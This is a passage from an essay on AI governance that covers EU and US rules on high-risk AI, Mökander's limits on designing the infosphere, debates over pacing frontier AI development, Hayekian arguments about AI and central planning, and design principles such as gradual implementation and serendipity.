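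In *AI Omnibus*, the civil liberties group ECNL expects companies to rush non-compliant systems to market before the postponed high-risk rules apply. It also complains that the EU made these changes without a proper impact assessment or public consultation, though the regulation mentions consulting stakeholders.

American federal agencies already have such duties under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from OMB, the White House's budget office. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety (quoted in Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*). Agencies must test these systems before using them and monitor them for adverse effects afterwards. They must also assess the systems' impact, with a focus on privacy, civil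 rights and civil liberties (ML Strategies, 2025). If an agency can't properly reduce the risk, it must stop using the system, which Article 27 does not require.

Agencies had a year to comply. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that they can grant waivers but must disclose them publicly. After the deadline of 3 April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, while others had reclassified some of their systems or still had work to finish, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely. Reclassifying a system may be right, but the definition makes it easy to do. An agency with an assisted design could argue that the caseworker's judgement, not the software's suggestion, is the principal basis for a refusal. The memorandum also gives the public no rights, so a claimant can't use it to challenge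 a refusal.

Neither set of rules sets a maximum error rate or specifies how heavily to weigh a mistake. The fictional office could report under Article 27 that full automation wrongly refuses 48% of claims from people with irregular records, describe its complaints procedure, and still meet that article's requirements. Other laws, such as anti-discrimination law, might stop the office from fully automating its decisions.

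Both sets of rules also apply only to AI, so neither would require an assessment of the manual design, even though its error rate is 12% and the assisted design's is 9%. Article 27 doesn't require the office to consider what claimants lose if it keeps the manual design. The American memorandum does address underuse by requiring agencies to remove barriers to adopting AI, but this general instruction doesn't replace a comparison of designs. Regulators could fill much of this gap by requiring a table like the ones above, with current practice in one column and error rates for groups named in advance.

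### Who chooses the numbers

Many people distrust such tables, with some reason, because they make political choices look like arithmetic. The tables for the fictional office include people who were wrongly refused money but not people who wrongly received it. An official who worried about fraud would have added a row for them. The tables also have no row for whether claimants understand the decision. Effects that nobody measures tend to be ignored, and an official who has already made up his mind can look for a price that supports his choice.

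But the office still makes a choice when it leaves out the numbers. If it picks full automation over the assisted design to save money, it is acting as if preventing a wrong refusal were worth less than €433, even if no one has done the division. Once the figure is public, a member of parliament can ask the minister to defend it. If the Australian government had published Robodebt's expected savings together with an estimate of the hours claimants would spend looking for old payslips, the political choice would have been easier to see.

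Reporting a break-even figure is also more honest than giving a single estimate of harm. An analyst who says that a wrong refusal costs €350 has decided in favour of automation without saying so, whereas reporting that automation is worthwhile only if that cost is below €433 leaves the decision to people who have to answer for it. Claimants should help decide which effects and groups go into the table, because they know about costs that officials never see. The legislature should set limits on error rates, since these determine how much risk a minority has to bear for everyone else's savings.

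Some harms are so serious that putting a price on them seems wrong, as when a refusal leaves someone homeless. A limit on how often they occur suits these harms better, but meeting that limit still costs money, and voters should know how much. With the split design, the fictional office could keep every group's error rate below 10% for €130,000 a year more than full automation, or €1.30 a claim.

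## How far a society can be designed

A benefits office can compare three designs and adopt one because somebody is in charge of it, but nobody is in charge of a society in that way. *On the Limits of Design* starts from Floridi's idea of designing the infosphere. Its author, Mökander, accepts that people can shape their future but thinks there are two limits on how far they can do so. The internal limit is that people with conflicting aims can't agree on a design. The external limit is that a complex society may turn out quite differently from the design even if everyone agrees on it.

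### People who want different things

Floridi's information ethics assumes that some states of the infosphere are better than others. Mökander points out that people still have to decide which states to prefer, and their values conflict. Training a hospital's software on more patients' records may make it more accurate, but it reduces those patients' privacy. Even one person can want incompatible things, such as cheap deliveries as a customer and better pay as a driver.

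Mökander mostly explains the internal limit through collective action problems, such as Hardin's pasture. He also uses David Hume's example of villagers who would all gain from draining a meadow but who each try to leave the work to the others. Hume's example doesn't quite illustrate his point, because the villagers agree on the blueprint and only fail to carry it out. An enforceable agreement to share the digging would solve their problem, but it would not resolve a disagreement in which half of them wanted a meadow and half a pond.

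### The pace of frontier AI

People who wanted to slow the development of AI faced both problems in late 2026. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing the development of the most capable models, following a September essay that called for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it.

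*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main announcement, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a vast quantity of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

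Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development. But companies that want a slower pace still have to agree on what to limit. A cap on computing power, for example, would suit a company that can train good models with less of it.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) calls Dario's essay a step in the right direction but says it doesn't go far enough. Anthropic's delay can do little to slow the whole field if its rivals keep training.

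An agreement among the companies could solve that problem, but it wouldn't settle Amodei and Lifland's disagreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. Much of this dispute is about facts, especially how long it will take to learn to make superintelligent AI safe. Evidence could narrow the dispute, but companies and governments have to choose a pace before they have that evidence.

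Floridi's answer to the internal limit works better for other policies than for the pace of AI development. In his replies to critics of *The Green and the Blue*, he says that societies don't need a single "human project". He compares such projects to chairs, which can be designed in endless ways within certain bounds. For societies, those bounds include human dignity and fundamental rights. France and Japan can therefore run their schools differently without having to convince each other. But a pause in AI development doesn't work if others keep racing, because the fastest developer determines when dangerous capabilities arrive for everyone.

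In the same replies, Floridi distinguishes coordination from cooperation. Alice and Bob coordinate if they cook separate meals in one kitchen without getting in each other's way, and they cooperate if they shop for and cook a meal together. He thinks markets are good at producing coordination but bad at producing cooperation unless the law intervenes. Pacing AI development would require cooperation, because rivals would have to decide on the limits together.

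### Orders that nobody planned

Mökander takes the external limit from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973), Hayek defined an order as an arrangement regular enough that people who know part of it can form correct expectations about the rest. Someone arranges a made order, or *taxis*, for a purpose, as a general arranges an army. A spontaneous order, or *cosmos*, grows out of the actions of many people and has no purpose of its own. English is an example, since nobody designed its grammar, yet it lets strangers understand one another.

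*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reconstructs Hayek's argument that a planner could not replace a spontaneous order such as a market because she would never have the knowledge it uses. This knowledge is scattered across society in incomplete and often contradictory fragments. Much of it is local and hard to put into words, and circumstances change so quickly that a planner who managed to collect it would often act too late. Prices let people make compatible decisions anyway. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they don't know why it is scarce. But prices do this only where institutions such as property rights and competition exist.

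Mökander concludes that well-meant interventions in AI can have unexpected results, because people react to them and others react in turn. He adds that designers depend on other people to use knowledge the designers lack. He expects the infosphere to be even harder to design than earlier environments because it is more complex, although people now have better tools for analysing it.

In the same book, Hayek accepted that people could deliberately design the general rules on which a spontaneous order rests. A parliament can't work out how every bakery and law firm should use AI, but it doesn't need to know that to ban social scoring or make developers pay for the damage their systems cause.

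### Whether AI can gather local knowledge

AI might give planners the knowledge that Hayek said they would never have. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that it can turn local know-how into data that a head office can own, and can help the office process far more data. They show this with a model of a firm, such as a café chain, that has a head office and two local managers. Each manager decides how much to invest in, say, learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat.

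The model has two important quantities. The first, λ, is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's investment. The second, α, is the share of the uncoordinated return that she could get without the head office, from 0 to 1. If her knowledge can't be transferred, the chain does better when she owns her café. She can then profit from what she learns even if she falls out with the head office, so she has more reason to learn it. If AI makes the knowledge transferable, central ownership is better whenever

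λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could get half the return on her own, central ownership is certain to be better when coordination multiplies the return by more than 2.5. It may also be better below that threshold.

The head office must also be able to handle all the information. For a chain of N similar cafés, of which the office can process K at a time, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

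Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is again 0.5. If the office can process ten cafés, λ must exceed about 15, but if AI lets it process all 100, λ need only exceed about 1.5.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this centralisation in retailing. In the 1980s, a system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent shops instructions on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. American retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. These examples show that a firm can plan a great deal from the centre, but it still relies on a market to set prices, such as the price of the sugar Mrs. Fields bought.

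AI could also move knowledge from headquarters to local owners. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that much of a franchise's know-how, such as how to manage supplies and marketing, is already at headquarters. With capable AI, the owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand as well as a large chain does and might no longer need the franchise. Whether AI centralises decisions therefore depends partly on how many people have access to it. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one firm can support sweeping conclusions about socialism.

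Hayek's followers think the hope of planning with AI repeats an old mistake. Boettke and Giguère, in *Markets and machines*, recall that people had similar hopes for wartime planning, scientific management and cybernetics. That record justifies caution, though it doesn't show that AI will fail too. It might fail for the reason Martinelli (2024) gives in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*. He argues that abolishing the market would also abolish the entrepreneurs whose initiative drives it, and that neither AI nor careful planning can recreate them.

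The AI company Thinking Machines has used Hayek's argument. In a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by DBx (2026) on the blog Cafe Hayek, the company describes productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting" and privately held, and says a centralised intelligence would have the same trouble as a central planner.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* makes the most useful of the Hayekian replies, which is that optimists about planning ignore the differences between kinds of knowledge. Some knowledge already exists but is scattered, such as how much peppermint ice cream each shop sold yesterday, and AI can help collect it. Other knowledge doesn't exist until people make choices. Nobody knows how many travellers would pay €30 for a robotaxi to the airport until a company offers the ride, and the travellers themselves may not know whether they would.

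A planner could run trials, as companies do, but she would have to let people try ideas she thought were bad, which would mean giving up some control. AI also adds to what she needs to know, because people who use it can do more, and do it faster. It has therefore weakened Hayek's case against planning a supply chain much more than his case against planning a society.

### Too early or too late

A government that wants to control a new technology also has to decide when to act. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission early in the twentieth century, which thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it threw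 up from untarred roads.

The EU's AI Act shows both halves of the dilemma. The European Commission proposed it before ChatGPT existed, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models later. And because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, more systems will reach the market before those rules apply and be mostly exempt from them. In his 2026 paper on normative inflation, Floridi notes that people often argue for non-binding rules because they fear locking in bad ones too early. He accepts this argument for the first stages of regulation, but repeated failure to enforce soft rules uses up time in which a technology is still easy to change.

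Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can correct later. A hospital buying diagnostic software wouldn't need to predict what will go wrong if it signed a two-year contract, insisted on records that another supplier's software can read, and made sure its doctors still practised without AI.

A delay helps with Collingridge's dilemma only if people learn something useful in the meantime. Anthropic can improve its security in six weeks, but it can't learn much about how a model will affect millions of users while nobody is using it.

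### Builders who shape the rules

Designing a society is also difficult because some people have far more influence over the design than others. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, argued in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) that a technology can settle political questions that nobody has put to a vote. One of his examples is a tomato-harvesting machine that researchers at the University of California developed. Plant breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes to suit it, much as people now adapt environments to suit AI. Only large farms could afford the machine, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

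Floridi applies Winner's argument to AI in his 2026 paper. A few companies control most of the computing power and employ many of the specialists, so they can exploit the gaps between regulators. Once a system is widely used, many people also have an interest in keeping it as it is. Floridi adds that the leading AI companies can write private safety rules to suit themselves and then cite those rules as evidence that public regulation is unnecessary.

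Amodei's proposals for legislation deserve a close look because the laws would bind his own company, Anthropic. Mowshowitz lists the principles behind them, including testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Such evaluators would make it harder for Anthropic to conceal a problem, so the proposals aren't simply self-serving. Still, a leading company that helps write the law may favour requirements it can already meet but its smaller rivals can't.

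Power is also central to Grunwald's reply to *The Green and the Blue*, in which Floridi set out 69 articles for a mature information society. Grunwald sees some value in a "grand narrative" of this kind, because people need an idea of how the world ought to be before they can improve it. But he objects that Floridi writes as if everyone agreed on what "good" politics is. The articles include no procedure for resolving conflicts, which Grunwald calls the core element of politics. They also don't settle who shapes infraethics. In practice, a few companies do much of this through their software, and no electorate has authorised them.

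Grunwald nevertheless argues that people can stop or steer digitalisation, because they write every line of code and could have written it differently. His conclusion holds even now that AI writes much of the code, because people still decide which systems to build and release.

Floridi praised this reply and explained that his article was a shortened version of a book. He then clarified what he meant by a "mature" society but did not address power or the missing procedure. His 2026 paper, which identifies who benefits from weak rules, is much closer to Grunwald's position.

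### Mökander's five principles

Mökander offers policy-makers five principles for working within the limits of design. The principles are general, and their usefulness depends on the policies that follow from them.

Holistic design means dealing with a problem as a whole, because solving one part separately can make others worse. For example, the authorities for competition, copyright and data protection could jointly assess AI summaries in search results. If they worked separately, each might approve the summaries without considering whether Wikipedia would lose future editors. But a joint assessment requires more knowledge than three separate ones, so holistic design makes Hayek's problem harder.

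The dual-system approach takes into account that organisations must carry out a policy before it can affect the problem. The EU set dates for its high-risk rules, but the technical standards weren't ready in time. A future law could instead take effect 18 months after the standards are published, and hospitals, employers and the people whom AI systems assess could help write the standards. Their involvement would follow Ostrom's principle that people affected by rules should have a say in changing them. Tying the law's start date to the standards would give companies on the standards committees a reason to work slowly, so the law would also need a final deadline.

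With gradual implementation, policy-makers introduce a change in stages and adjust it as they learn. A city could license 50 robotaxis in one district and allow more only if they rarely crashed or blocked the road. This is probably the most useful of the five principles, because the city discovers local facts that no planner could have known while the rules are still easy to change. But some problems appear only on a large scale. Waymo's cars blocked traffic during San Francisco's power cut partly because so many of them requested help at once, a problem that a trial with 50 cars might never have revealed.

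Tolerant design applies Floridi's tolerant paternalism by informing people's choices without choosing for them. A video platform could ask new users whether to base recommendations on what they watch, with neither answer preselected. This eases the internal limit, because users who want different things don't have to agree. It doesn't help when one person's choice endangers others, such as the choice to have a chatbot help make a biological weapon.

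The last principle, design for serendipity, means leaving room for valuable discoveries people weren't looking for. Mökander takes it from Reviglio's *Serendipity as an emerging design principle of the infosphere* (2019). A recommender can make such discoveries more likely by mixing stories chosen for each reader with stories everyone sees and stories picked at random. A regulator could require large news apps to offer this mix as an option.

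### What serendipity costs

Mökander acknowledges that serendipity conflicts with accuracy, which for a recommender means predicting what people will choose. Suppose an app shows ten stories a day to each of a million readers, and they open 20% of the stories it chooses based on their reading history and 5% of those it picks at random.

| | Ten personalised stories | Eight personalised, two random |
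|---|---|---|
| Stories opened per day | 2,000,000 | 1,700,000 |
| Share of stories opened | 20% | 17% |
| Random stories opened | 0 | 100,000 |

The random stories reduce the publisher's openings by 300,000 a day, or 15% of the total. If editors instead chose the two stories for everyone, and readers opened 10% of them, the overall share opened would be 18%. The publisher would lose fewer openings, but all readers would come across the same surprises.

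These figures may overstate the long-term loss from showing random stories. A reader who opens a random story about astronomy might read about astronomy for years, and an app that relied only on her past reading might never have found that interest. The app learns about her interests by showing her the story, just as the robotaxi company learns by offering a new route. But most random stories will be irrelevant, so a publisher should count how many readers finish them or come back to the subject, as well as how many open them.

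The right amount of randomness also depends on the task. Choosing two in ten news stories at random does a reader little harm, but a patient could die if a hospital's software gave random answers about two in ten mammograms.

### Limits that remain

Mökander's principles work best where people can try several designs on a small scale and reverse the bad ones. A city can do this with robotaxis, and a publisher with recommendations. Nobody can test different global speeds of AI development this way, because everyone lives with the result of whichever speed prevails and can't go back and choose another if that result is a catastrophe.

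The principles also do little about power. They are advice for policy-makers, so they depend on policy-makers being able to act on them. Consultation under the dual-system approach may even strengthen the largest companies, because they can send lawyers and engineers to every meeting and a claimants' group may have only one volunteer to send.

Floridi's 2026 paper mentions a more forceful method: controlling the computing power that developers need, through measures such as export controls on advanced chips and duties to report large training runs. Export controls limit the supply of chips, so they can slow a developer who would ignore a declaration. With reporting duties, a government can learn of a training run while it still has time to intervene. Both measures give power to the governments that control the chips, and rival states may not trust them with it. Amodei and Lifland could both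 support these controls and still disagree about whether to use them for a pause.
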